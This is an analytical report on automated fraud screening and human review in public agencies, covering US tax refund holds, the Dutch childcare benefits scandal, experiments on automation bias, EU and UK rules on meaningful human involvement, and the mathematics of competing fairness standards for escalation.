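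Actual victims of identity theft wait much longer. In 2026, they waited almost 20 months on average, and more than 500,000 of their cases were still open at the end of the filing season, The Center Square reports. Their waits don't measure the harm from a false alarm, because the fraud in their cases was real.

Delays also affect returns outside the identity-theft program. The IRS processed nearly 139 million individual returns in the 2026 season (National Taxpayer Advocate, 2026) and suspended more than 14 million of them, about one in ten, according to The Center Square. More than a million taxpayers waited an average of 5.5 weeks for their refunds. Erin Collins, the National Taxpayer Advocate, says in the Journal of Accountancy that technology worked well for most people, but those facing identity theft, language barriers or disabilities often need help from a knowledgeable employee.

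The filters also protect taxpayers and public money. Bloomberg Law's *IRS Prevents Loss of $7 Billion With Identity Theft Detection* reports that the IRS cut the rate at which it selected legitimate returns by 52% in 2024. That could mean a fall from 60% to 29% or from 10% to 5%, which would leave very different numbers of people affected.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

In the Netherlands, parents can claim a childcare benefit, which the tax authority pays in advance and checks later. During the 2010s, the authority wrongly stopped or reclaimed this benefit from tens of thousands of families. The government resigned in January 2021, after a parliamentary inquiry condemned how the families were treated.

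The authority used a risk model to score applications, and staff manually checked those with the highest scores. Until 2018, the model took account of whether an applicant was a Dutch citizen, which the country's data protection regulator later ruled discriminatory. Officials also investigated whole groups of parents, such as those who used a childminding agency suspected of fraud. A parent could therefore become a suspect because of their nationality or someone else's conduct.

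The Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2026), a letter from the Dutch finance ministry to parliament, sets out five signs that officials had treated a parent with bias:

- They stopped the benefit without assessing the individual case.
- They demanded too wide a range of documents.
- They carried out a "zero tolerance" investigation.
- They noticed that information was missing but didn't ask for it.
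- They refused or reduced the benefit over the slightest irregularity.

Together, these practices meant that a parent with a missing receipt could have to repay a whole year's benefit. Parents had already spent the money on childcare, so a demand covering several years could leave them tens of thousands of euros in debt.

By the end of 2025, 69,577 people had applied for compensation and the government had recognised 43,753 as victims, according to the Ministerie van Financiën's *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen* (2026). Each recognised parent is entitled to at least €30,000. The formula includes 25% of the amount the parent lost, as compensation for material harm, and €500 in non-material damages for each half-year the problem lasted, so eight years of suspicion and delay would count for €8,000. The average award was about €40,400, and 1,864 parents received more than €90,000.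 Total payments under the main scheme had passed €1.7 billion, according to answers published by the Eerste Kamer (2026), the Dutch senate.

The number of genuine victims is in dispute. Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026) reports an investigation by the newspaper NRC, whose sources said the government had wrongly recognised at least 20,000 parents as victims. Officials allegedly ignored internal warnings about this, which slowed help for real victims. Sandra Palmen, the minister responsible for the compensation, called the account incorrect and incomplete.

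Part of the dispute concerns parents who lost the benefit because they had supposedly not replied to a letter. Palmen argues that the mailing records prove only that the authority sent a standard letter, not whether or how a parent answered. The government could settle the matter only by reassessing every family, which she refuses to do because it would cause further delay and distress. If NRC's estimate is right, there could still be almost 24,000 genuine victims.

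Compensation required another review, with its own errors and queues. Officials did a quick first check and did not recognise about 14,740 parents as victims, but recognised them after a full assessment, which allowed more time and let parents tell their own story. These parents make up a third of all recognised victims. By the end of 2025, parents and others had filed 19,903 objections, of which 11,200 had been closed.

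Parents who had further losses, such as a home or income, can apply for more money. By June 2026 there were over 20,000 applications, and the ministry expected about 26,000 in total. The ministry thought the original procedure, in which a committee assessed each person's actual losses, would take at least another 10 to 20 years. It has since steered applicants towards two faster routes that use standard amounts, and aims to compensate everyone by the end of 2027.

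One of these routes was handling about 300 applications a month in September 2026 and needed to reach at least 675, as Hart van Nederland's *Toeslagenherstel dreigt weer te vertragen, staatssecretaris grijpt opnieuw in* (2026) reports. In the 15 months to the end of 2027, the route would complete 4,500 cases at the lower rate and about 10,100 at the higher one.

Money may not repair the harm to children. The government had promised to re-examine the files of affected families whose children had been taken into care, but EenVandaag's *Woede bij ouders en kinderen toeslagenaffaire* (2026) reports that the re-examination will not go ahead for now. In November 2026, a court in The Hague held the state liable for harm to the children of one affected parent, according to Blik op nieuws' *Staat ook aansprakelijk voor schade die kinderen van specifieke toeslagenouder hebben geleden*.

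### Why some reviews stay small

The Dutch case is extreme, and most people under review face nothing like it. In Britain, the median extra delay for approved Universal Credit advances is one day. Both systems used software to refer people to officials, so automated selection alone can't explain the difference in harm.

| Review | What happens to the money | What the person may have to prove | Typical length |
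|---|---|---|---|
| British benefit advance | Payment waits for approval | That the request is genuine | One extra day |
| US identity-theft filter | Refund held | Their identity | Several months |
| US tax credit audit by post | Refund held | That they qualify for the credit | About six months without a reply |
| Dutch childcare benefit | Benefit stopped and past payments reclaimed | That past claims were correct | Often years |

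Holding a payment hurts most when a person needs it to live on. A month's delay to a $5,700 refund is much harder on someone who earns $17,100 a year than on someone who earns ten times as much. Paying first and checking later can also cause hardship. The Dutch authority did this, and the families it wrongly pursued ended up in debt for money they had already spent. An agency that pays during a review therefore needs a fair way to decide whether to take the money back.

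The burden of proof matters at least as much, especially when someone doesn't reply. In a US tax credit audit, a taxpayer who doesn't respond loses the entire credit. Dutch officials could stop a parent's benefit if the parent didn't answer, without looking further into the case. These rules make it easy for an agency to close a case, but they are hardest on people who have moved, can't read the letter well or don't have the right documents. If such people are more common in one group, that group would face more wrongful refusals even if escalation rates were equal.

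Time limits can keep a review short if they bind the agency as well as the person under review. An American taxpayer has 30 days to answer the first audit letter but may wait much longer for the refund. Dutch law set deadlines for compensation decisions and required the government to pay penalties when it missed them. In June 2026, the country's highest administrative court concluded that these penalties were no longer an effective incentive. Palmen conceded that the system could not expand enough to help so many parents on time. As in the queue model, when more cases arrive than reviewers can finish, a deadline only determines how many cases count as late.

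## Whether reviewers correct the machine's errors

Reviewers make mistakes, and a group whose members are sent to review more often is more exposed to those mistakes. Agencies that use scores to choose cases often point out that a person makes every final decision, but that does not remove this exposure.

### Two stages of error

Suppose a system never refuses anyone by itself and sends every doubtful case to a person. For genuine users,

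wrongful refusal rate = wrongful escalation rate × reviewer error rate,

where the reviewer error rate is the share of genuine users under review whom the reviewer refuses. The table uses the wrongful escalation rates from the first identity-check example, 5% in group A and 15% in group B.

| What happens to escalated cases | Group A refused | Group B refused | Gap (percentage points) | Ratio (B ÷ A) |
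|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| The operator refuses them all without review | 5.0% | 15.0% | 10.0 | 3 |
| Reviewers are wrong 10% of the time | 0.5% | 1.5% | 1.0 | 3 |
| Reviewers are wrong 10% of the time for A and 20% for B | 0.5% | 3.0% | 2.5 | 6 |
| Reviewers are wrong 10% of the time for A and 3.3% for B | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0 | 1 |

Reviewers who are wrong 10% of the time prevent nine in ten of the refusals that would happen without them. The gap between the groups shrinks from 10 percentage points to 1, but genuine users in group B are still three times as likely to be refused. To make the outcomes equal, reviewers would have to be wrong about group B a third as often, or 3.3% of the time. Even then, genuine users in group B would be three times as likely to have to wait.

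Reviewers may also struggle with the same cases as the software. Suppose they wrongly refuse 2% of genuine users with clear documents and 20% of those with blurred ones. If blurred documents make up a tenth of group A's escalated cases and half of group B's, reviewers wrongly refuse 3.8% of the genuine users escalated from group A and 11% of those from group B. If the system escalates 5% of genuine users in group A and 15% in group B, the final refusal rates are 0.19% and 1.65%. Genuine users in group B are then refused almost nine times as often, even though reviewers treat identical documents the same way. An operator therefore needs to measure reviewers' accuracy on the cases the system escalates, because their accuracy on ordinary cases could be much higher.

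### Following a machine's advice

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output and discount evidence against it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites evidence of this bias in AI-assisted decisions, including medical diagnosis, and notes that its strength seems to depend on the task, the interface and how accountable people are. A reviewer with this bias might uphold a fraud referral despite good documents, or miss a problem because the software did not flag it. People can also ignore good advice from a machine, which *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) calls algorithm aversion.

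Selective adherence means following a machine's advice more readily when it fits a stereotype. A reviewer who trusts all referrals equally passes on whatever inequality the system has produced, while one who is quicker to believe referrals of a stereotyped group adds to it, as in the third row of the table.

Green and Chen (2019), in *Disparate Interactions*, tested how a risk score changes people's judgments of criminal defendants. They trained a model to predict who would miss a court date or be arrested again, using the records of 47,141 Americans whom courts had released before trial. The model used age, type of offence and criminal history, but not race. They then recruited 554 people online, showed each one descriptions of 25 defendants that included race and gender, and paid them more for accurate predictions. Only some participants saw the model's score.

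The score made participants more accurate, but they would have done better to copy it. Participants without the score rated as high risk 17.7% of the defendants who went on to comply with the terms of their release. The rate was 14.8% for participants with the score and 10.1% for the model alone. The more confident participants were, the worse they tended to do, and they could not tell whether the model had been accurate on the cases they saw.

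To measure the score's effect, Green and Chen compared the two sets of participants' predictions about the same defendant. If *c* is the average prediction without the score, *t* is the average with it, and *r* is the score itself,

influence = (*t* − *c*) ÷ (*r* − *c*).

A score's influence is how far it moves people's predictions toward it, as a fraction of the gap between their unaided estimate and the score. If people who don't see the score put a defendant's risk at 30%, the score is 40%, and people who see it say 37%, its influence is 0.7. When the score was lower than the unaided estimate, its influence was about 0.6 for both Black and white defendants. When the score was higher, its influence was 0.68 for Black defendants and 0.54 for white defendants. Participants also predicted a higher risk than the score in 30.0% of their predictions about Black defendants and 22.0% of those about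 white defendants.

Part of this pattern arose because participants counted the same facts twice. They tended to go above the score for defendants with many earlier arrests and convictions, which the model had already taken into account. Such records were more common among the Black defendants. Once the researchers allowed for such differences, a defendant's race did not predict whether participants went above the score, but it still predicted how much the score influenced them when it was higher than their own estimates.

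The effect was small in absolute terms. Where the score was higher than people's own estimates, it raised the average prediction by 7.5 percentage points for Black defendants and 6.3 for white defendants. This difference was statistically significant when the researchers analysed each prediction separately, but not when they compared averages for each defendant. The participants were members of the public, and judges may behave differently.

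Green and Chen's follow-up, *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, added loan applications and tested several ways of presenting the score. Almost every version improved accuracy, but none led people to rely more on the model when it was more accurate, and none eliminated racial bias in how they used it. NeurIPS's *Unexpected Consequences of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, a summary of a talk on these experiments, adds that seeing risk scores made participants more averse to risk. A reviewer who became more cautious in this way might refuse more genuine users.

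### A test with bankers and recruiters

In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues describe a larger experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre with 1,411 banking and human resources professionals in Italy and Germany. Each professional chose between two applicants for a job or loan, 12 times. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed arithmetic and decided how much of a loan to repay, so the professionals could earn more by choosing well.

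About a third of the professionals had no help, a third had advice from a "generic" AI, and a third had advice from a "fair" one. The generic AI used gender and nationality, and favoured men strongly and Germans less strongly. The fair AI ignored both. The researchers told the professionals which kind they had and warned users of the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

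| Advice | Gender | Nationality |
|---|---|---|
| None | Favoured women | Favoured Germans |
| Fair AI | No clear preference | Favoured Germans |
| Generic AI | Favoured men | Favoured Germans |

Despite the warning, the professionals followed the generic AI, which discriminated against women, as readily as the fair one. They did not follow either very closely. Even when the AI's advice clearly favoured one applicant, they chose that person only about 55% of the time, although most would have earned more by always taking the advice. Their scepticism didn't protect women, because they were just as sceptical of the fair AI.

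Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that people overrode the fair AI partly to suit their own preferences. They also found that personal preferences affected choices about equally with fair advice, generic advice or none. The fair AI therefore doesn't seem to have made the professionals' own biases worse, but it left the preference for Germans in place. In interviews with 13 participants, the professionals put their employer's interests ahead of their own view of fairness and asked for clearer guidance on when to overrule an AI. Choosing between two applicants differs from reviewing a case that software has flagged as suspicious, so the experiment can't supply an error rate for the two-stage formula.

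Gaudeul and colleagues cite earlier experiments on selective adherence. In the first, participants saw a prediction of a teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence. They were no more likely to follow it when it came from an algorithm than from a human expert, so the researchers found no automation bias. The second experiment, which also varied the teachers' ethnic background, gave the same result. However, participants were more willing to accept a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, whether an algorithm or an expert had made it.

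The researchers later repeated the design with Dutch civil servants, soon after the childcare benefits scandal, and found neither automation bias nor selective adherence. The scandal may have made officials more alert to discrimination. These results suggest that selective adherence is not specific to machines and can vary with the reviewers and their recent experiences.

### Evidence from courts and child protection

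Some reviewers reduce a system's inequality. In Pennsylvania, child welfare staff use a risk score to help decide which reports of neglect to investigate. If they had followed the algorithm, the gap between the shares of Black and white children selected for investigation would have been 20%. Over four years, their decisions brought it down to 9%. *Ghosting the Machine* (2023) cites this research and explains that the staff looked at each case as a whole and adjusted for the algorithm's limitations. A smaller gap in investigations doesn't prove that the staff made fewer mistakes than the algorithm would have, since that depends on which children were at risk.

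Judges who review risk scores have often made racial disparities worse. Virginia's judges gave Black defendants harsher sentences than others with the same risk score, according to *Ghosting the Machine*. From 2011, Kentucky required courts to consider a risk score before trial, and the tool recommended release without bail money for 90% of defendants. Green and Chen describe an analysis in which the share actually released this way rose only slightly, to 35%, before falling back, with no effect on racial disparities. But *Ghosting the Machine* cites another analysis, which found that disparities grew because judges ignored lenient recommendations more often for Black defendants than for similar white ones.

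*Better Together?* (2025), a randomised trial in child protection, offers stronger evidence about the effect of showing people a score. It compared teams that could see an algorithm's risk score with teams that could not. The score estimated a child's chance of entering foster care within two years. Among children with below-average scores, racial disparities in later harm were smaller when teams could see the score. The trial shows that a score can help people treat groups more equally, but it doesn't show how often people caught the algorithm's mistakes, because no child's case was decided by the algorithm alone.

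*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) takes a more pessimistic view. It argues that people often overrule algorithms in the wrong cases, so giving them discretion is unlikely to prevent harm. Police officers, for example, have followed an algorithm's incorrect advice even when their job was to oversee it and they were free to reject the advice. The Pennsylvania result is evidence that reviewers don't always make things worse. It also suggests that reviewers may do better when they have information the model lacks and know some of its weaknesses.

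### Two fair parts and an unfair whole

Testing the software and the reviewers separately can miss a problem, because a fair classifier and a fair reviewer may produce unequal results together. *A Unifying Post-Processing Framework for Multi-Objective Learn-to-Defer Problems* (Charusaie and Samadi, 2024) proves this with an example of four equally common kinds of case, in which everyone is a genuine user who ought to be approved.

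| Kind of case | Group | Classifier alone | Reviewer alone | Best combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | Approves | Refuses | Approves (classifier decides) |
| 2 | A | Refuses | Approves | Approves (reviewer decides) |
| 3 | B | Approves | Approves | Approves (either decides) |
| 4 | B | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses (either decides) |

The classifier and the reviewer each approve half of each group, so an auditor who checked either one alone would find no difference in approval rates. In group A, the classifier is right about one kind of case and the reviewer is right about the other. The most accurate system leaves the first kind to the classifier and sends the second to the reviewer, so everyone in group A gets the right answer. In group B, the classifier and the reviewer make the same mistakes, so it doesn't matter who decides. The combined system therefore approves all of group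 A and half of group B.

Escalation helps group A because the reviewer has information the classifier lacks. A similar gap could arise if reviewers could read the damaged British documents that the software couldn't handle, but not the foreign ones. A reviewer who could handle the fourth kind of case would close the gap completely, but improving the classifier's average accuracy might not help.

In this example, any combination that gets more than half of all cases right is unfair. The operator could make the groups equal only by routing group A's cases badly, which would harm that group without helping group B. Charusaie and Samadi recommend designing the classifier and the escalation rule together, with a limit on the difference in final outcomes. Their method requires estimating how reviewers would decide each kind of case, so an operator would need good records of reviewers' decisions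 and of the right answers.

### Designing the review

An operator can hide the score from reviewers, as DWP does with Universal Credit advances, so that they can't copy it. But reviewers then lose useful information. In Green and Chen's first experiment, people made fewer false alarms when they could see the score, and in the child protection trial the score helped reduce disparities. Hiding the score makes most sense when a model is known to be less accurate for some groups, or when reviewers can get better evidence by examining the case themselves.

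A compromise is to ask reviewers for their own opinion before they see the score. Green and Chen's results give only weak support for this. Of the 156 participants who described how they had used the score, 79 started from it and adjusted, while 58 formed their own view first. The two groups were equally accurate on average. But participants chose their own method, so the comparison isn't a fair test of requiring everyone to form their own view first.

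Even when the score is hidden, reviewers know that the software picked the case. If 30% of referred claims are fraudulent, a reviewer who knows this may approach every claim in the queue with suspicion. DWP's method of mixing in control cases makes a claim's presence in the queue weaker evidence of fraud. If half the queue were a random sample with a fraud rate of 10%, the overall rate would be 20%. However, this method puts more genuine claimants through a review. An agency could avoid this by using invented test cases, provided that reviewers couldn't recognise them.

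Control cases can also help measure reviewers' errors if a second, more thorough review establishes the right answer, but the estimate is imprecise when there are few cases. In the identity-check example, group B has 150 genuine users under review. If a second review found that 10% of them had been wrongly refused, the margin of error would be about five percentage points. An operator would need several times as many cases to compare small groups reliably.

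Reviewers also need enough time. The legal report *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) quotes a warning that people without the time, context or skills to judge a case may "rubber stamp" what an algorithm has prepared. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* cites research in which time pressure and complex tasks made people rely too much on automated advice. *Computer Says No* (2021) reports that reducing mental load can lessen automation bias.

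Faster reviews would shorten the queue, but the added errors would affect group B more than group A. If rushing raised the reviewer error rate from 10% to 15% for both groups, reviewers would wrongly refuse an extra 0.25% of genuine users in group A and 0.75% in group B. An operator that wants short waits and careful decisions may have to hire more reviewers or escalate fewer cases.

Authority to overturn the software's suggestion matters only if reviewers feel able to use it. Both *Computer Says No* and *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* cite evidence that people rely less on automation when they have to answer for their decisions. It also matters which mistakes they have to answer for. If managers investigate every fraudster a reviewer approves but never check the genuine claimants the reviewer refuses, refusing is the reviewer's safest choice. Managers could counter this by checking samples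 of both approvals and refusals.

Feedback is important because people are poor at judging their own accuracy. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), which summarises the Joint Research Centre's experiment, recommends giving decision-makers data on their performance and possible biases, along with guidance on when to overrule an AI. Ugale's *Bias in the Loop* (2026) makes a similar case to US agencies that use AI to detect fraud. It warns that examiners may rely too much on a risk score or look mainly for familiar kinds of fraud, and argues that pilots and audits should test how people use the tools as well as the model's accuracy.

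### What counts as meaningful human involvement

European law uses human involvement both to define which decisions it restricts and to protect people subject to automated decisions. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

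Article 22 of the GDPR covers decisions based "solely" on automated processing, but an organisation can't avoid it by having someone approve whatever the software suggests. Guidance endorsed by the EU's data protection authorities states that human review must be more than a token gesture, and that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision.

Two rulings by the EU's Court of Justice make the requirement more demanding. According to *Better together*, an article about human oversight under the EU's AI Act, these rulings established a link between fairness and human intervention. In the 2022 passenger data case, the court required officials to review every automated match individually before acting on it. Officials must have clear, objective criteria for this review and apply them consistently and without discrimination. In the 2023 Schufa case, the court held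 that a credit agency's score can itself be an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to offer a contract.

The Schufa ruling matters for escalation because the court considered how much influence a score has. If officials nearly always refuse the claims a model flags, a court might treat the flag as the real decision, even though an official signs the refusal. It is less clear whether a referral would legally count as a decision if the official then approves the claim. A one-day delay probably has no "similarly significant" effect, but someone whose tax refund is held for months would have a better argument.

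The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 puts the test into legislation by defining a decision as based solely on automated processing if no human is meaningfully involved in taking it. Anyone assessing this must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling, and ministers can make regulations about what counts as meaningful. The Act generally lets organisations make significant decisions by software alone if they tell people about those decisions and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter conditions apply to decisions that use sensitive data, such as information about health or ethnic origin.

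These safeguards don't apply when a person is meaningfully involved from the start, so an agency has a reason to describe its reviewers' role as meaningful. Claimants may still have other protections, such as a right of appeal or a claim under equality law. But they could be worse off with a reviewer who usually follows the software without much thought than with an openly automated decision and a right to human review.

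Article 14 of the EU's AI Act approaches the problem through the design of "high-risk" systems, which include those that public authorities use to decide whether people qualify for essential benefits. Gaudeul and colleagues note that it requires human oversight to prevent or minimise risks to fundamental rights. The people who oversee a system must be able to:

- understand its abilities and limits, and watch for faults
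- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- ignore, override or reverse its output
- intervene or stop the system

Another article requires organisations that use high-risk systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. For systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, two qualified people must generally confirm a match before anyone acts on it. This rule doesn't cover checks that only confirm a claimed identity, such as comparing a selfie with a passport.

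The EU has postponed these duties to December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act, such as decisions about benefits, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The Act will require overseers to know about automation bias, but the professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment followed discriminatory advice even after an explicit warning. Article 14 sets no maximum error rate for reviewers. Neither it nor the GDPR and UK provisions on automated decisions require operators to compare reviewers' error rates between groups.

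## Standards of fair escalation and why they conflict

The EU and UK rules on human involvement do not specify which rates, if any, should be equal between groups. At least six standards are plausible, and a system can meet one while failing another badly. Better engineering would ease some of these conflicts, but others are mathematically unavoidable.

### Six candidate standards

In the table, *e* is a group's escalation rate, *w* its wrongful escalation rate and *h* its hit rate. *s* is the share of automated decisions that are correct, *k* is the average burden of a review on a genuine user, and *o* is the share of genuine users whom either the software or a reviewer approves.

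| Standard | Formula | What an operator needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| Equal escalation rates | *e*(A) = *e*(B) | Which cases the system escalated |
| Equal wrongful escalation rates | *w*(A) = *w*(B) | Who was genuine, including people nobody reviewed |
| Equal hit rates | *h*(A) = *h*(B) | Reviewers' verdicts on escalated cases |
| Equal accuracy among automated decisions | *s*(A) = *s*(B) | The right answers for a sample of automated decisions |
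| Equal expected burden | *w*(A) × *k*(A) = *w*(B) × *k*(B) | Who was genuine, and what each review cost them |
| Equal final outcomes | *o*(A) = *o*(B) | The right answers for a sample of final decisions |

Equal escalation rates are the easiest standard to check, because an operator needs only its logs and each person's group. The standard also doesn't depend on reviewers' verdicts, which may be biased. But one group's cases may be harder, as the older pupils' mathematics questions probably were in *Knowing When to Defer*. To equalise abstention rates there, developers would have to let the models make predictions for older pupils that were likely to be wrong, or withhold good ones for younger pupils. An operator can also meet the standard by making one group worse off and helping nobody. In the first identity-check example, it could send another 1,000 genuine users from group A to review,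 which would raise that group's escalation rate to group B's 15.6%.

With equal wrongful escalation rates, genuine users have the same chance of review whichever group they belong to. The standard's main attraction is that this chance doesn't depend on how many other members of their group commit fraud. But it is hard to find out who was genuine. *Anterior's Approach to Fairness Evaluation of Automated Prior Authorization System* applies a related standard to the company's health-insurance software, comparing the model's error rates between groups without requiring equal approval rates. It measures errors against the decisions of nurses who saw the same documents, so a bias that the nurses shared with the software wouldn't count as an error.

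Equal hit rates mean that a reviewer who opens an escalated case from either group is equally likely to find a problem. Agencies can check this with the verdicts they already hold. A low hit rate for one group can mean that the system escalates its members on weak evidence. But hit rates can also differ when the system applies the same standard of evidence to everyone, and they omit the problem cases that the system missed.

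Equal accuracy across groups in automated decisions protects only people whose cases are decided automatically. An operator could meet this standard by sending every difficult case from one group to human review, no matter how long the wait.

Equal expected burden considers how much a review burdens people as well as how often they are wrongly escalated. If a system wrongly escalates 5% of genuine users in group A and 15% in group B, and a review takes 60 minutes for group A and 20 minutes for group B, the average burden is 3 minutes per genuine user in both groups. An operator can therefore reduce an unfair burden by hiring staff or accepting more kinds of document, even if it can't fix the software. However, stress and the stigma of suspicion are harder to add up than hours, and genuine users in group B would still be three times as likely to have to prove themselves.

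Equal final outcomes cover the reviewers as well as the software. Charusaie and Samadi write the final decision as

*y* = *rm* + (1 − *r*)*f*,

where *r* is 1 if the system escalates the case and 0 if it doesn't, *m* is the reviewer's decision and *f* is the software's. They describe three versions of equality, each allowing a small difference δ between groups. "Demographic parity" compares the approval rates of everyone in each group. "Equality of opportunity" compares only people who ought to be approved, as in the table. "Equalised odds" also compares people who ought to be refused. If one group really contains more fraud, an operator could achieve demographic parity only by approving more fraudsters or refusing more genuine users, so the second version is easier to defend. None of the three includes delay. A genuine user who waits six months and then gets the money counts the same as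 one who gets it at once.

Equal final outcomes are also hard to maintain, because reviewers' error rates can depend on the mix of cases they receive. *Too Much of the Same* (2026) tested how people decide cases that a model has passed to them, and found that they were less accurate on whichever type of case made up most of their queue. An exploratory analysis suggests one reason: after a long run of identical answers, people given an unbalanced mix were more likely to switch to a wrong one. An operator that moves a threshold to equalise outcomes also changes the mix of cases in the queue, which may change the reviewer error rates it used to choose the threshold. In a fraud queue where four in five people are genuine, this effect would lead reviewers to make more mistakes about the genuine ones.

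### The arithmetic of unequal base rates

Rearranging the earlier formula for the hit rate, with *b* for a group's base rate and *c* for its catch rate, gives

*w* = [*b* ÷ (1 − *b*)] × [(1 − *h*) ÷ *h*] × *c*.

If two groups have the same hit rate and the same catch rate but different base rates, their wrongful escalation rates must differ. For example, suppose an agency screens two groups of 10,000 claimants, with a fraud rate of 2% in group A and 4% in group B, and has a hit rate of 20% and a catch rate of 80% in both. In group A, it catches 160 of the 200 fraudsters and escalates 640 of the 9,800 genuine claimants, or 6.5%. In group B, it catches 320 of the 400 fraudsters and escalates 1,280 of the 9,600 genuine claimants, or 13.3%.

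To lower group B's wrongful escalation rate to 6.5%, the agency would have to let one of the other rates differ from group A's.

| Group B's results | Wrongful escalation rate | Hit rate | Catch rate | Genuine claimants escalated |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Hit and catch rates match group A's | 13.3% | 20% | 80% | 1,280 |
| Wrongful escalation and catch rates match | 6.5% | 34% | 80% | 627 |
| Wrongful escalation and hit rates match | 6.5% | 20% | 39% | 627 |

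Canetti and colleagues credit the general result to Alexandra Chouldechova and to Jon Kleinberg and colleagues. It applies to human investigators as much as to software. The conflict disappears only if the groups have equal base rates, the system catches nobody, or it never escalates a genuine user. More accurate software shrinks the gap between the groups' wrongful escalation rates without changing their ratio. At a hit rate of 80%, the rates would be 0.4% in group A and 0.8% in group B, still about double.

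The second row is better than the first because it catches just as many fraudsters and wrongly flags 653 fewer genuine claimants. A model that separates honest from dishonest people equally well in both groups would be expected to produce this result, because fraud is easier to find where there is more of it. An agency that insisted on equal hit rates and equal catch rates would therefore be requiring a model that separates honest from dishonest people less well in group B. Whether the agency can achieve the second row depends on the information available about group B. If it can't, it has to choose between more false alarms and more missed fraud.

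The formula doesn't show that any two real groups have different base rates, and an agency that gets the base rates wrong can mistake the effects of its own errors for a mathematical necessity. Suppose half of group B's recorded fraud, among both escalated cases and random checks, involves genuine claimants who couldn't find a document. The true base rate is then 2%, the same as group A's. The true hit rate is 10%, and the agency wrongly escalates 14.7% of genuine claimants in group B. Its records would still show a base rate of 4%, a hit rate of 20% and a wrongful escalation rate of 13.3%, which looks like the unavoidable result of more fraud. But since the true base rates are equal, the arithmetic wouldn't prevent the agency from matching all three of group A's rates.

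The US tax audits show how this could happen, because a taxpayer who doesn't answer the audit letter loses the credit even if eligible. A base rate also depends on what an agency counts as a problem. For example, overclaimed credits and hidden income show opposite racial patterns.

### Why hit rates and thresholds can disagree

The hit rate averages over everyone above the threshold, so it depends on how far above it they are. Economists call this problem infra-marginality, because the average includes cases well above the threshold, not only those near the margin.

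In this invented example, a model estimates each claimant's risk of fraud, and its estimates are perfectly calibrated in both groups. The groups differ only in their riskiest 100 members.

| Estimated risk | People in group A | People in group B |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1% | 820 | 820 |
| 5% | 80 | 80 |
| 30% | 100 | 0 |
| 50% | 0 | 100 |

With a threshold of 20% for everyone, the agency escalates 100 people from each group. The hit rate is 30% in group A and 50% in group B. The agency has applied the same rule to both groups, but an outsider might conclude from the hit rates that it suspects group A on weaker evidence.

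Now suppose the agency lowers the threshold for group B alone to 5%. It escalates 180 people from that group, 54 of whom have committed fraud. Both groups then have a hit rate of 30%, so comparing hit rates would not reveal the double standard. The agency has sent 76 more people from group B who had not committed fraud to review, on evidence that would never have led to a review in group A. The wrongful escalation rate in group B rises from 5.3% to 13.4%, while group A's stays at 7.3%.

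A better test compares the cases closest to the threshold. After the change, the lowest-risk people escalated from group A have a 30% chance of being fraudsters, compared with 5% for those from group B. This test requires scores as well as verdicts, and enough cases with scores close to the threshold.

The argument that Britain's model for Universal Credit advances overestimates older people's risk is based on their low hit rate. Infra-marginality weakens this argument too, because a well-calibrated model could produce the same low rate if many older claimants scored just above the threshold. DWP could distinguish the two explanations by comparing refusal rates for older and younger claimants with the same score.

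### Classifiers that hand over some decisions

Canetti and colleagues asked how much of this conflict an operator could avoid by letting the software decline to decide. They assume its scores are already well calibrated within each group. They prove that if the software must decide every case, a single threshold can't in general equalise the hit rate across groups. Using a separate threshold for each group can equalise it for most sets of scores. Separate thresholds can instead equalise the share of negative answers that are correct, but they generally can't equalise both at once.

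With two thresholds per group and a human reviewer for the scores in between, an operator can equalise both measures among the software's decisions, but the groups' escalation rates may still differ widely. In one of the paper's examples, group 1's scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1, while group 2's cluster around the middle. The software decides every case in group 1 but sends cases in group 2 with scores between about 0.39 and 0.61 to the reviewer. Among the software's decisions, 75% of "yes" answers and 75% of "no" answers are correct in both groups, and the false positive and false negative rates also match. However, 32% of group 2 must wait for a human decision, compared with nobody in group 1.

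That example works because both groups have the same base rate. Canetti and colleagues match all four measures when base rates differ by using escalation to change the distribution of scores. The operator picks a distribution that both groups could share, then sends just enough people at each score to human review that those remaining in each group have that distribution. For instance, suppose software gives everyone a fraud risk of either 10% or 90%.

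| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---:|---:|
| People with a 10% risk | 80 | 50 |
| People with a 90% risk | 20 | 50 |
| Escalated | 30 with a 10% risk | 30 with a 90% risk |
| Left for the software | 50 at 10%, 20 at 90% | 50 at 10%, 20 at 90% |

The software is now left with identical sets of people from the two groups, so any rule that ignores group membership will be equally accurate for both. The escalation rates are also equal, at 30%, but the system has escalated 27 of group A's 74 genuine users (36%) and 3 of group B's 50 (6%). Everyone it sent to review had a score that would ordinarily have counted as clear.

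The same thing happened when Canetti and colleagues tried the method on real scores. The scores, from a commercial tool called COMPAS, estimated the risk of reoffending for 5,278 Black and white defendants in Broward County, Florida.

| Rule | Measures equalised | Defendants handed over |
|---|---|---|
| Two thresholds per race | Accuracy of "yes" and of "no" answers | Under 20% of all defendants |
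| Hand over Black defendants only | All four | About 36% of all defendants |
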